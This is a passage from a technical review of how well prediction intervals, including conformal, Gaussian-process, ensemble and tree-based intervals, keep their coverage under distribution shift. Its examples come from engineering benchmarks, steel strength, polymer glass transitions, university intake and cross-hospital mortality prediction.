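- Four conformal methods adjust another model's intervals on held-out source data. Split conformal prediction puts a constant margin around LightGBM's point prediction. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) adds a margin to LightGBM's quantiles, and conformal Gaussian process regression multiplies the Gaussian process's standard deviation by a constant. The fourth method weights the calibration cases and gives no interval for 85% of target cases under hard shift, so the comparisons below leave it out.

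All intervals have a nominal level of 95%. The study repeated every test with five random seeds, which changed the data split and the networks' starting weights. It used at most 3,000 training and 2,000 test cases.

The study tuned each method on source data only, as an engineer would have to before using a model in new conditions. For most methods, it fitted eight candidate settings on 80% of the training cases, chose the one with the best interval score on the other 20%, and refitted it on all the training cases. The Gaussian process had three candidate kernels, the functions that determine how its predictions vary with distance.

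### Coverage, width, error and interval score

The table gives averages over the seven datasets. Width and RMSE are percentages of the outcome's range in each dataset, taken over source and target data together. The last column gives each method's average rank among the 11 on the interval score, where 1 is best.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, overlapping shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift | RMSE, random split | RMSE, hard shift | Rank, hard shift |
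|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 5.7 |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29 | 6.1 | 30.3 | 7.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31 | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41 | 5.1 | 36.2 | 6.0 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 4.4 |
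| LightGBM quantiles | 81% | 81% | 48% | 25 | 5.0 | 19.0 | 7.1 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 27 | 5.0 | 39.1 | 7.0 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31 | 5.2 | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67 | 4.6 | 21.4 | 5.0 |

Under hard shift, a different method is again best on each criterion. Split conformal prediction has the lowest RMSE, NGBoost has the narrowest intervals and the quantile forest has the best average rank. The conformal Gaussian process has the best coverage, which is still 20 points below the nominal level.

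The deep ensemble does much better on the random split than Kompa and colleagues' ensemble did, covering at least 92% of outcomes on every dataset. Its networks predict a variance as well as a mean, so its intervals include the noise in the outcomes. Five of the seven datasets appear in both studies. On the power plant data, the older ensemble covered only 40% of outcomes.

Split conformal prediction, NGBoost and the quantile forest have the lowest RMSE under hard shift, but they cover only 40% to 55% of outcomes. In split conformal prediction, for example, coverage is low because the intervals don't widen as the errors grow. They always extend 11% of the outcome's range to either side of the prediction. On the random split, that is 2.3 times the RMSE, which is more than enough for 95% coverage. Under hard shift, the RMSE is 18.0% of the range, so the same margin is only 0.6 times the RMSE.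 Unbiased normal errors would give 46% coverage at this ratio, and the actual coverage is 48%.

Across the 11 methods, coverage under hard shift has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with interval width and 0.3 with RMSE. Methods with higher coverage therefore achieved it mainly through wider intervals, and their errors were, if anything, slightly larger.

Across datasets, coverage tended to fall more where errors grew more. From the random split to hard shift, the median method's RMSE grew 1.4-fold on the power plant and turbofan data, 14-fold on Naval and 70-fold on Yacht. Over all 77 method-dataset pairs, the rank correlation between RMSE growth and coverage loss was 0.74. Much of this correlation may reflect differences between the datasets, because each supplies 11 of the pairs. An engineer who sees errors grow after deployment has good reason to distrust the intervals, but cannot use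 a low RMSE to choose the method with the best coverage.

Under the overlapping shift, NGBoost has the best average rank on the interval score, 4.3, although its intervals cover only 81% of outcomes. The intervals are narrow, and many of the misses are presumably small. Slightly wider intervals would have scored better. At the 95% level, the score penalizes each miss by 40 times its distance from the interval. Widening every interval by a small amount ε at each end would add 2ε to the average width but, with 19% of outcomes outside, remove about 0.19 × 40ε = 7.6ε from the average penalty. The quantile forest ranks almost as well, at 4.4, and covers 92%.

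### Extrapolation and conditional shift

Under hard shift, mean coverage across the 11 methods is 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two with conditional shift, so the overall average of 56% is not typical of either group. Every method's coverage is closer to 95% under conditional shift than under extrapolation.

The two examples of conditional shift here caused modest errors, but a different fault or a worse winter could have caused larger ones. These results therefore don't show that conditional shift is generally milder.

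The ranking of methods also changed. The two Gaussian process methods had the highest average coverage under hard shift, but they were the worst on the air-quality data, at 71% and 72%. A follow-up on one seed tracked coverage by month. On held-out hours from before December, all the methods in this follow-up covered at least 93%. From December to March, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of hours, the deep ensemble 77% to 84%, and CQR 86% to 93%. Coverage did not decline gradually, so tests on the autumn data would not have predicted the drop.

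### Why the intervals fail

Decision trees cannot follow a trend beyond their training data. A tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether a building's glazing exceeds 17%, and predicts from the training cases that had the same results. If the training buildings have at most 25% glazing, no learned threshold separates 25% from 40%, so the tree gives the same prediction and interval for two buildings that differ only in having 25% and 40% glazing.

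On the energy data, the quantile forest and CQR predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%. The observed average at 40% was 25.4. Tree-based methods covered 2% to 4% of the target cases there, and none on the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed. Conformal calibration doesn't solve the problem, because it sets the margin from source cases on which the trees were accurate.

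Gaussian processes do widen their intervals away from the data, but the kernel determines by how much. The study's default kernel, the radial basis function, sets the correlation between the outcomes at two inputs a distance d apart to

$$\rho=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length-scale ℓ is estimated from source data. Take the simplest case, a single training case without noise whose outcome is an amount a above the model's prior mean. At distance d, the model predicts a value ρa above the prior mean, with standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where s is the standard deviation before any data. At one length-scale, ρ is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.80s. At three length-scales, ρ is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost exactly s. The prediction has then returned to the prior mean, and the 95% interval is 3.92s wide whatever the outcomes in the target are.

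On the energy data, the Gaussian process predicted an average of 21.9 at 40% glazing, lower than the trees' average, and its intervals widened. On Naval with the default kernel, it covered every target case, but its intervals were 1.99 times as wide as the outcome's range. An interval from the lowest outcome to the highest would have achieved the same coverage at about half the width. After tuning replaced the default kernel with a Matérn kernel, coverage dropped to 80% and width to 1.39 times the range.

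The deep ensemble's intervals are too narrow for another reason. The ensemble combines the means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ of its five networks into a total variance

$$\frac15\sum_{i=1}^5\sigma_i^2+\frac15\sum_{i=1}^5(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The second term increases when the networks disagree. Beyond the training data, each network continues roughly in a straight line. If all five continue in a similar direction, they disagree little, so the term stays small even when the true relation bends away from their predictions.

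The ensemble's members still tended to disagree more on the riskier predictions. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between the ensemble's interval width and its absolute error was 0.65, while coverage was 60%. Suppose a model states standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 for three cases and its errors are 4, 8 and 12. The standard deviations rank the errors perfectly, but every outcome lies outside its 95% interval. Multiplying the standard deviations by 4 would bring every outcome inside its interval and keep the ranking.

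The same correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23 for LightGBM's quantiles and the quantile forest, and about zero for the constant margin of split conformal prediction. Widening these intervals by a multiplier could raise coverage but would not show which predictions were risky.

### Coverage in the worst group

Lawal and colleagues also divided each test set into groups and recorded the lowest coverage in any group with at least 15 cases. For concrete, yachts and ships, the groups are bands of the shift variable. For the other datasets, the groups are based on a different variable, such as humidity at the power plant.

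Under the overlapping shift, most methods' coverage was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in their worst group than overall. The deep ensemble covered 91% overall and 81% in its worst group, and split conformal prediction covered 89% and 79%. The conformal Gaussian process, whose intervals respond to distance from the data, had a smaller gap, covering 94% overall and 90% in its worst group.

Chance accounts for some of this gap, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, measured this effect in image classification. When they calibrated each of four groups separately, average coverage was 90% as intended, but the worst group was 1.8 to 4.5 points lower. A valid method would have produced a similar gap. If all four groups have true coverage of 90%, the expected gap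 is about 3 points with 125 cases per group and about 8 points with 15.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that group-based measures are highly sensitive to how the groups are defined and need many cases in each group.

The benchmark groups the turbofan engines by remaining life, which is the outcome itself. This focuses attention on engines close to failure, where maintenance decisions matter most. But even an ideal forecaster has uneven coverage when cases are grouped by outcome. The ideal weather forecaster described earlier has 90% coverage for every state of the atmosphere, but only 58% coverage on days when the temperature turns out to be 3 degrees above average, because the forecasts for those days are often too low. On the turbofan data, CQR covered 95% of cases on the random split but 85% in the worst band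 of remaining life. A gap of this size can occur without any shift.

### Calibrating on rows or on whole engines

The turbofan dataset has many rows for each engine, one for every operating cycle. If an analyst assigns rows to training and calibration at random, most engines end up in both. The model has then been trained on other cycles of the calibration engines, so its errors on the calibration rows are smaller than on a new engine. The calibration rows are therefore not exchangeable with the new engine's rows, and the margin computed from them is too small.

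The benchmark avoids this by keeping each engine's rows together, as *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2022) had done with this family of datasets. Lawal and colleagues then measured the effect of not keeping them together. They changed only the calibration split and kept the test engines and settings the same. They tested both versions on new engines from the source, without distribution shift.

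| Method | Coverage, by engine | Coverage, by row | Worst band, by engine | Worst band, by row | Width, by engine | Width, by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% | 66 | 50 |
| CQR | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% | 54 | 48 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% | 74 | 52 |

Widths are again percentages of the outcome's range. Calibrating by row made the intervals narrower and the coverage worse for all three methods. An analyst who also tested on random rows from the same engines might miss the worse coverage and see the narrower intervals as an improvement, because the test errors would be too small, just as the calibration errors were. The same problem can arise with several admissions of one patient or several measurements of one steel sample.

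### Settings chosen on source data

Tuning helped as long as the target overlapped the source. On the random split, it improved LightGBM's interval score by a median of 14% and NGBoost's by 7%. Under hard shift, the median change was zero for most methods.

For each tuned method, dataset and seed, the benchmark compares the improvement on the source's validation cases with the improvement on the test cases:

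| Test cases | Rank correlation of the improvements | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.33 | 59% |
| Overlapping shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

The settings can still matter under hard shift. On Naval, tuning the kernel reduced the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 100% to 54% and made its interval score about five times as bad. On the energy data, it raised coverage from 25% to 72% and improved the score by 60%. Source data can show which kernel fits well within the source's range, but kernels that agree there can behave very differently outside it.

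An engineer who expects to extrapolate therefore can't rely on the settings that score best on the source. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels or network designs. They also suggest preferring models whose extrapolations agree with known physics, for example that a response can only increase with speed, but did not test this suggestion.

### What the rankings can support

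No method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven datasets under hard shift. The quantile forest was best on the turbofan and air-quality data, split conformal prediction on concrete, CQR on Naval, the deep ensemble on energy, the quantile network on the power plant, and the conformal Gaussian process on yachts. Tree-based methods had the best score on two of the five extrapolation tests. Trees cannot extrapolate a trend, but their constant predictions do relatively little harm if the outcome levels off.

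To test whether any methods were consistently better, the study used the Friedman test, which compares average ranks. For k methods on n datasets with average ranks $\bar R_j$, its statistic is

$$\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

With the 11 hard-shift ranks in the table above and seven datasets, the statistic is 0.636 × 12.7 = 8.1. It would average 10 if all the methods were equally good, and it would have to exceed 18.3 to be significant at the 5% level. The study reports p-values of 0.63 for the hard shift, 0.23 for the random split and 0.24 for the overlapping shift.

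With so few datasets, the test can detect only large and consistent differences, so these results don't show that the methods are equivalent. For the usual follow-up test to distinguish two methods, their average ranks would have to differ by about 5.7 places out of a possible 10. The largest difference in the table is 3.5. This benchmark could therefore miss a method that is moderately better on most engineering problems.

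Ranks also don't show how good the scores are. The conformal Gaussian process ranks first on the yacht data with coverage of 32%, which is useless in practice. Its coverage averages 75% over the seven datasets, but that average includes both the yacht result and coverage of 100% on concrete and 99% on the turbofan data. An engineer who knows only the average can't tell whether to expect intervals that are too narrow or too wide.

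The five seeds repeat the same seven shifts, so they do not make up for the small number of datasets. Each dataset has only one shift variable and one threshold. Three datasets come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests, and only the air-quality data follow a device in the field over time. The study did not rescale the deep ensemble or the other probabilistic models after training, so its results do not show whether a multiplier estimated on source data would bring the ensemble's coverage closer to 95% under hard shift, or whether the multiplier would have to be estimated from target outcomes.

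## Steel, polymers and university intake: narrow intervals with large errors

In the engineering benchmark, methods with wider intervals tended to cover more of the target. Someone who has already chosen a method needs to know whether its intervals widen when its errors grow. Three studies from 2026 each include a test in which errors grew by between about 60% and 280%, while the mean interval width rose by at most 9% and sometimes fell.

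### Steel from a new data source

*SteelAgent* tests models that predict a steel's tensile strength, in megapascals (MPa), from its composition and heat treatment. Tensile strength is the highest stress a steel withstands before it breaks. The data come from *SteelBench v1.0* (2026), which pools 1,636 records from sources such as the design handbook MMPDS, the Japanese institute NIMS, the website Kaggle and laboratory measurements. The records cover 594 grades (standard compositions) in 17 families, such as carbon steel and duplex stainless steel.

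The study split the data in four ways. One split assigns individual records at random, so the training data may still contain records of the same grade and source as those in the test set. The other three hold out whole grades, whole families or whole sources. The intervals come from conformalised quantile regression with gradient-boosted trees, at a nominal level of 90%.

| Held out | Records | R² | RMSE (MPa) | Coverage | Mean width (MPa) |
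|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 1,636 | 0.846 | 114 | 91.0% | 378 |
| Grades | 1,636 | 0.705 | 175 | 83.1% | 357 |
| Families | 1,357 | −0.054 | 218 | 76.1% | 385 |
| Sources | 1,636 | 0.125 | 277 | 37.6% | 412 |

The RMSE column comes from a separate run of gradient boosting on nearly the same records, so it only approximates the errors behind the other columns. For new sources, the RMSE is 2.4 times as large as on the random split, but the intervals are only 9% wider. For new grades, the RMSE grows by half and the intervals become slightly narrower.

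R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean, would also be misleading here. It is higher for new sources than for new families, although coverage for new sources is only half as high. R² measures the errors relative to the spread of the outcomes, which differs between the splits.

Coverage on new sources is even lower than expected from the RMSE. Half the mean interval width is 206 MPa, or 0.74 times the RMSE, which would give 54% coverage if the errors were unbiased and normal. A systematic offset could explain the difference. If predictions were off by an average of 245 MPa in one direction, with a standard deviation of 129 MPa around that offset, the RMSE would still be 277 MPa but coverage would be 38%. Intervals that are narrowest where the errors are largest could have the same effect, and the published averages are consistent with both explanations.

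For one quenched and tempered steel, *SteelAgent* gives a predicted strength of 1,746 MPa and a 90% interval from 1,546 to 1,945 MPa. The 399 MPa width is typical of all four splits, so an engineer can't tell from the width whether to expect coverage of 91% or 38%. The system converts the interval into a probability that the steel meets a specification by treating half the width as 1.645 standard deviations. For a required minimum of 1,600 MPa, the resulting probability is 89%. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 277 MPa, it would be 70%.

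The same paper includes a simulation with 12 groups of cases and a split conformal margin. With random holdouts, coverage averaged 90.6% over 20 runs (standard deviation 2.0 percentage points). With two randomly chosen groups held out, it averaged 54.3% (standard deviation 28.5 points). Coverage on the next new source may therefore differ widely from the 37.6% for steel.

The steel results don't show why coverage falls. A new source may supply different steels, which is covariate shift, or record strength differently, which is conditional shift, or both. For example, a handbook may list a guaranteed minimum strength where a laboratory lists a measured one.

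### Polymers from new classes and above the known temperature range

Han, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction*, predicted the temperature at which a polymer changes from glassy to rubbery. Their 7,367 polymers have an average glass-transition temperature of 417 K and a standard deviation of 113 K. They compared four splits:

- The random split divides the polymers into five parts and tests on each in turn.
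- The scaffold split holds out groups of polymers that share a ring structure or, if they have no rings, a backbone.
- The class split holds out one of 17 named classes at a time, such as the polyesters.
- The high-temperature split trains on the 80% of polymers with transitions below 524 K and tests on the other 1,480.

The model is a random forest that averages the predictions of 300 decision trees. Han and colleagues computed two kinds of interval. The first extends 1.645s to either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions, like the 90% interval of a normal distribution. The second uses split conformal prediction at a nominal level of 90% and sets aside a fifth of the training data for calibration. All values in the table except coverage are in kelvins.

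| Split | Mean absolute error | Tree spread | Tree coverage | Tree width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 45.2 | 96.7% | 149 | 89.9% | 119 |
| Scaffold | 31.2 | 51.9 | 96.2% | 171 | 85.1% | 119 |
| Class | 47.0 | 66.0 | 93.1% | 217 | 68.3% | 116 |
| High temperature | 95.7 | 37.5 | 23.8% | 124 | 21.4% | 103 |

The tree spread looks like a useful measure of uncertainty on the first three splits, where it rises with the error and its intervals cover more than 90% of outcomes. On the high-temperature split, the error is twice as large as on the class split, but the spread falls to its lowest value.

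The spread measures how much the trees disagree, so an error that all the trees share does not increase it. Suppose three trees predict 500, 505 and 510 K, and the true value is 600 K. The spread is 4 K and the interval runs from 498 to 512 K, but their average is 95 K too low.

In the high-temperature test, as in the engineering benchmark, the trees cannot follow a trend beyond their training data. No tree can predict more than 524 K, and every test polymer lies at or above that temperature, so all the trees predict too low. They also tend to agree, because many of their predictions are close to 524 K.

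The spread of the trees' predictions can also be too large. A single tree's prediction may depend on only a few training polymers, so it is noisy, and averaging 300 trees removes much of that noise. The trees' predictions can therefore vary more widely than the forest's errors, which may explain the 97% coverage on the random split.

The spread is still somewhat informative at high temperatures, where its correlation with the absolute error is 0.58, higher than on any other split. As with the deep ensemble on the engineering data, interval width ranks the errors fairly well, but the intervals are far too narrow.

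In the class split, the calibration data contain no polymers from the new class, so the conformal margin stays at about 58 K while the errors nearly double. For polyphosphazenes, which have a backbone of phosphorus and nitrogen, conformal coverage is 22%. In the high-temperature split, the margin shrinks to 52 K because the model makes smaller errors on the lower-temperature polymers left for calibration.

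The high-temperature test is harsher than a real search for heat-resistant polymers. Han and colleagues chose its test cases by their outcomes, which a chemist can't do in advance. Some candidates in a real search would turn out to have low transition temperatures, and the intervals might cover those. Choosing cases by outcome lowers coverage even for an ideal forecaster, as in the weather example. Han and colleagues also tested intervals for only one type of model, and other models might give wider intervals on the same polymers.

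### University intake after a change in admission rules

Vietnamese universities publish a quota of places for each degree programme before admissions. Mai and Kang (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, predicted how many students each programme would enrol. Their model combines the quota with machine-learning predictions, and gives the quota more weight when a programme seems likely to fill it exactly. They tested it on 5,385 programmes in 2024, holding out whole universities. They then trained it on the 2024 data and tested it on 2,179 programmes in 2025, after the government abolished separate early-admission rounds.

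The nominal 90% interval for a programme's intake extends $\hat q\,\hat\sigma$ to either side of the prediction, but never below zero. Here $\hat\sigma$ is the size of the error predicted for that programme by a regression fitted to the 2024 errors, and $\hat q$ is a multiplier set on calibration universities. The regression has five inputs: the predicted intake, the previous year's intake, the quota, the disagreement among six models, and the previous year's deviation from the quota. If a programme enrolled F times its quota, the deviation is |F − 1|.

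| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (students) | 11.32 | 18.50 |
| Coverage | 89.3% | 74.6% |
| Mean width (students) | 65.6 | 51.2 |
| Programmes that filled their quota exactly | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Mean deviation from the quota, previous year | 0.165 | 0.065 |
| Mean predicted error size | 5.27 | 4.25 |

The intervals became narrower because the deviation input comes from the previous year. The 2024 intervals used deviations from 2023, when 39% of programmes filled their quotas exactly. The 2025 intervals used deviations from 2024, when 63% did. For example, a programme that enrolled 70 students for 100 places in 2023, and exactly 100 in 2024, has a deviation of 0.30 in the calculation for 2024 and 0 in the one for 2025. The regression predicts smaller errors for smaller deviations, so the mean predicted error size fell by 19%, which accounts for most of the 22% fall in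 width. But only 10% of programmes filled their quotas exactly in 2025, and the errors grew.

Some of the apparent stability in 2024 may have come from inaccurate reporting. That year, 71 universities reported an intake exactly equal to the quota for every programme, which suggests that some of them copied the quota. Without those universities, the model's mean absolute error in 2024 was 14.45 instead of 11.32. Part of the increase in error in 2025 may therefore reflect more accurate reporting.

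To check whether the fall in coverage came from calibrating on the same universities used for the point model, Mai and Kang repeated the analysis with separate universities for the two steps. Coverage still fell, from 92.4% in 2024 to 71.7% in 2025, and the mean interval width fell even further, from 85.8 to 49.3 students.

They also tried intervals of constant width, which can't shrink in response to a misleading input. These intervals were 62.2 students wide and covered 83.3% of outcomes in 2025. Coverage was 92.0% in the fifth of programmes with the smallest previous intake but only 65.8% in the fifth with the largest, where the adaptive intervals covered 76.4%. A planner concerned about large programmes would still have reason to prefer the adaptive intervals.

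The comparison can't isolate the effect of the new admission rules. The 2025 students were also the first to take a reformed school-leaving exam, and more students sat the exam than in 2024. Of the 298 universities, 141 had not yet published their 2025 intake, and these were more often private or international than the rest. The 2,179 programmes exclude any whose quota had more than doubled or fallen by more than half. Coverage was similar, at 74.0%, when Mai and Kang included those programmes.

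### What the widths depend on

If the error distribution keeps its shape but the errors double in size, intervals must also double in width to keep the same coverage. The table compares the change in error with the change in interval width, using the random split as the baseline for steel and polymers and 2024 as the baseline for intake. Errors are RMSE for steel and mean absolute error for the rest.

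| Test | Error multiplied by | Width multiplied by | What sets the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, new sources | 2.4 | 1.09 | Predicted quantiles and a calibration margin |
| Polymers, new classes, conformal | 1.9 | 0.98 | Calibration errors |
| Polymers, high temperature, conformal | 3.8 | 0.87 | Calibration errors |
| Polymers, high temperature, trees | 3.8 | 0.83 | Disagreement between trees |
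| Intake, 2025 | 1.6 | 0.78 | Predicted error size and a calibration multiplier |

The quantities in the last column depend on source errors, the new inputs, or both, but not on target outcomes. A purely conditional shift therefore leaves the interval widths unchanged, as in the early-discharge example. A covariate shift can change the widths, but only according to a relation learned from the source. The intake study shows that this relation can make the intervals narrower as errors grow.

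An analyst could separate the two kinds of shift by reweighting held-out source cases so that their inputs resemble the target's, then recomputing coverage. Any remaining gap between this figure and coverage on the target would suggest conditional shift or inputs missing from the data. None of the three studies reports this comparison for coverage. The method also requires source cases that resemble the target, and there may be few or none for a new class of polymers.

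Han and colleagues grouped their results by structural similarity, which provides a rough substitute. They scored each test polymer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the closest training polymer, and computed conformal coverage for each range of scores.

| Similarity | Random | Scaffold | Class | High temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 69% | 61% | 61% | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 76% | 76% | 67% | 3% |
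| 0.6 to 0.8 | 88% | 87% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 and above | 95% | 94% | 82% | 48% |

Even on the random split, coverage is lower for polymers that are less similar to the training data. But the similarity score alone can't explain the difference between the splits, because coverage among the most similar polymers still falls from 95% on the random split to 82% on the class split. These polymers may differ from the training data in ways the score misses, or the relation between structure and temperature may differ between classes.

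Similarity also failed as a practical warning. Han and colleagues used a gradient-boosting model that made no prediction when similarity was below a threshold. They chose the threshold by holding out scaffolds from the training data and aiming for a mean absolute error of at most 30 K. On new classes, the model still made predictions for about 98% of polymers, and its error was 43.2 K, compared with 43.3 K without the threshold. The held-out scaffolds were too similar to the remaining training data to show how strict the threshold needed to be.

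## Predictions for hospitals the model has not seen

Steel predictions had their lowest coverage on records from new sources. Hospitals face the same problem when they use a model trained on other hospitals' patients. Testing at several new hospitals measures the model's performance at each one, but the tester still has to combine the results, and which method scores best can depend on how they are combined.

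Suppose a tester tries two methods, both designed for 90% coverage, at two hospitals with equal numbers of patients. The errors in the table are in percentage points.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Pooled coverage | Pooled error | Average error within hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 80% | 100% | 90% | 0 | 10 |
| Method 2 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 3 | 3 |

Pooling the patients favours method 1, because its excess misses at hospital 1 are offset by having fewer than expected at hospital 2. The average coverage error within hospitals favours method 2. Pooled coverage is the right figure for a patient drawn at random from both hospitals, but with method 1, staff at hospital 1 would see twice as many misses as they expected. Pooled coverage also depends on the mix of patients. If hospital 1 treated 80% of the patients, it would be 84% for method 1 and still 87% for method 2.

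### What changes between hospitals

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that clinical models should usually be expected to do worse at a new hospital. They describe several differences:

- **Patients.** Diet, environment and past medication vary by region, so diseases are more common in some places than others.
- **Tests.** Clinicians often order a test because they suspect an abnormal result. Which patients have a result, and when, therefore depends on local habits as well as on illness.
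- **Instruments.** Machines, reagents and reference values differ between laboratories.
- **Recording.** Two hospitals can use the same coding system and still give equivalent blood tests different codes.
- **Treatment.** In one dataset, pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to survive than other pneumonia patients, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these data would underestimate their risk at a hospital without that practice.

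The outcome can also mean different things at different hospitals. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* (2026) reports on a model that predicted stays of more than four days after lung surgery and was less accurate at another hospital. One dataset counted the stay from the end of the operation, but the documentation for the other gave neither the starting point nor the rounding rule. Hospitals can also differ in their discharge criteria and how they manage chest tubes, so a stay of more than four days may not reflect the same kind of recovery in both places.

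Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, measured how much inputs differ between hospitals. They trained classifiers to tell which of two US hospitals an intensive-care patient came from. The average AUROC was 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient from one hospital higher than a random patient from the other, so guessing would give 0.5.

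They also applied models from one hospital to patients at another, predicting the remaining days in intensive care. Ordinary conformal intervals fell short of 90% coverage in 60% of these tests, sometimes by as much as 30 percentage points. The 60% alone is weak evidence of a problem, since even a valid method would by chance fall slightly below 90% in nearly half of the tests. Weighting the calibration cases to resemble the new hospital reduced the share of tests below 90% coverage to 10%, but the average interval grew from 7.9 to 34 days. The hospitals were so easy to tell apart that few patients at the original hospital resembled those at the new one.

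### Mortality predictions for new hospitals and care units

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of pooled and within-hospital coverage. The task was to predict from first-day data whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. As in the image-classification tests, each prediction is a set of possible outcomes, so set size replaces interval width. Because the outcome is binary, the set can contain survival, death, both or neither.

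The prediction set includes each outcome whose score, one minus its predicted probability, is at or below a threshold calculated from the calibration patients. For a patient with a 40% predicted risk of death, survival has a score of 0.4 and death a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 gives a set with only survival, 0.7 gives both outcomes, and 0.3 gives an empty set, which cannot contain the true outcome.

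The eICU data contain 106,488 patients from 82 hospitals. The MIMIC-IV data contain 58,879 patients from six care units of a single hospital, so they test a change of unit, not of hospital. In every run, each hospital or unit had one of four roles: training the model, selecting patient groups, calibrating thresholds or testing. For eICU, You and colleagues made ten such assignments, each using about 60% of the hospitals for training, 10% for selection, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. For MIMIC-IV, they held out each unit in turn for testing and divided the other five among the remaining roles in three ways, which gives 18 assignments.

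Their method sets separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement. They chose the measurement whose availability varied most among the selection hospitals. In eICU, this was urine output in five assignments and the highest bicarbonate value in the other five. The method guarantees at least 90% coverage in both groups if calibration and test patients are exchangeable within each group, but this guarantee does not hold when the two sets of patients come from different hospitals.

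The main table compares this method with a single threshold for everyone and with separate thresholds for three levels of predicted risk. After pooling the test hospitals, the error is how far coverage is from 90%, in percentage points, in whichever of the two measurement groups is further off.

| Data and model | Single threshold | By measurement | By risk | Improvement from grouping by measurement (95% interval) |
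|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.91 (1.73 to 3.17) |
| eICU, XGBoost | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.34 (−0.08 to 1.07) |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.17 (1.09 to 1.94) |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.13 (1.76 to 4.52) |
| MIMIC-IV, XGBoost | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.83 (1.33 to 2.46) |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.87 (1.83 to 3.97) |

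Grouping by measurement reduced the average error in all six settings. Grouping by risk reduced it more in five of them, although its thresholds don't target the two measurement groups.

The improvement for XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, is doubtful on the eICU data. Only 1% of patients received a different prediction set. Coverage in the worse-covered group fell short of 90% by an average of 1.7 points under both methods. The improvement was in excess coverage, which dropped from 1.6 to 0.9 points and would not have helped a doctor worried about missed outcomes.

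You and colleagues then calculated the error separately at each of the 76 eICU hospitals that appeared in a test, and averaged the results. Grouping by measurement now reduced the error by only 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network, and increased it by 0.23 points for XGBoost.

### Weighting and cancellation

Pooling gives a hospital more weight in a group's result if the group is common there. For one group of patients, let $e_h$ be the coverage error at hospital h, $w_h$ the hospital's share of all test patients, $p_h$ the group's share of the hospital's patients, and $\bar p$ the group's share of all patients. The pooled error is then

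$$\sum_h w_h\frac{p_h}{\bar p}\,e_h=\sum_h w_h e_h+\text{Cov}_w\!\left(\frac{p_h}{\bar p},\,e_h\right)$$

The first term on the right weights the hospitals by size alone, so the weights are the same for every group. The difference between the two sums is $\sum_h w_h(p_h/\bar p-1)\,e_h$, which is a covariance because the ratios $p_h/\bar p$ average to 1.

For example, suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, and the group without a urine measurement makes up 20% of patients at the first and 60% at the second. The group's coverage is 10 points too low at the first hospital and 4 points too high at the second. Weighted by hospital size, the error is −3 points. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.5 and the covariance is 3.5 points, so the pooled error is +0.5 points. Pooled coverage looks nearly perfect because most of the group's patients are at the second hospital, where coverage is too high.

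Errors of opposite sign can also cancel when the hospitals' weights are the same for every group, as in the opening example. To measure this, You and colleagues calculate three errors for each method, all with hospitals weighted by size:

$$A=\max_g\Big|\sum_h w_h e_{hg}\Big|,\qquad D=\max_g\sum_h w_h|e_{hg}|,\qquad B=\sum_h w_h\max_g|e_{hg}|$$

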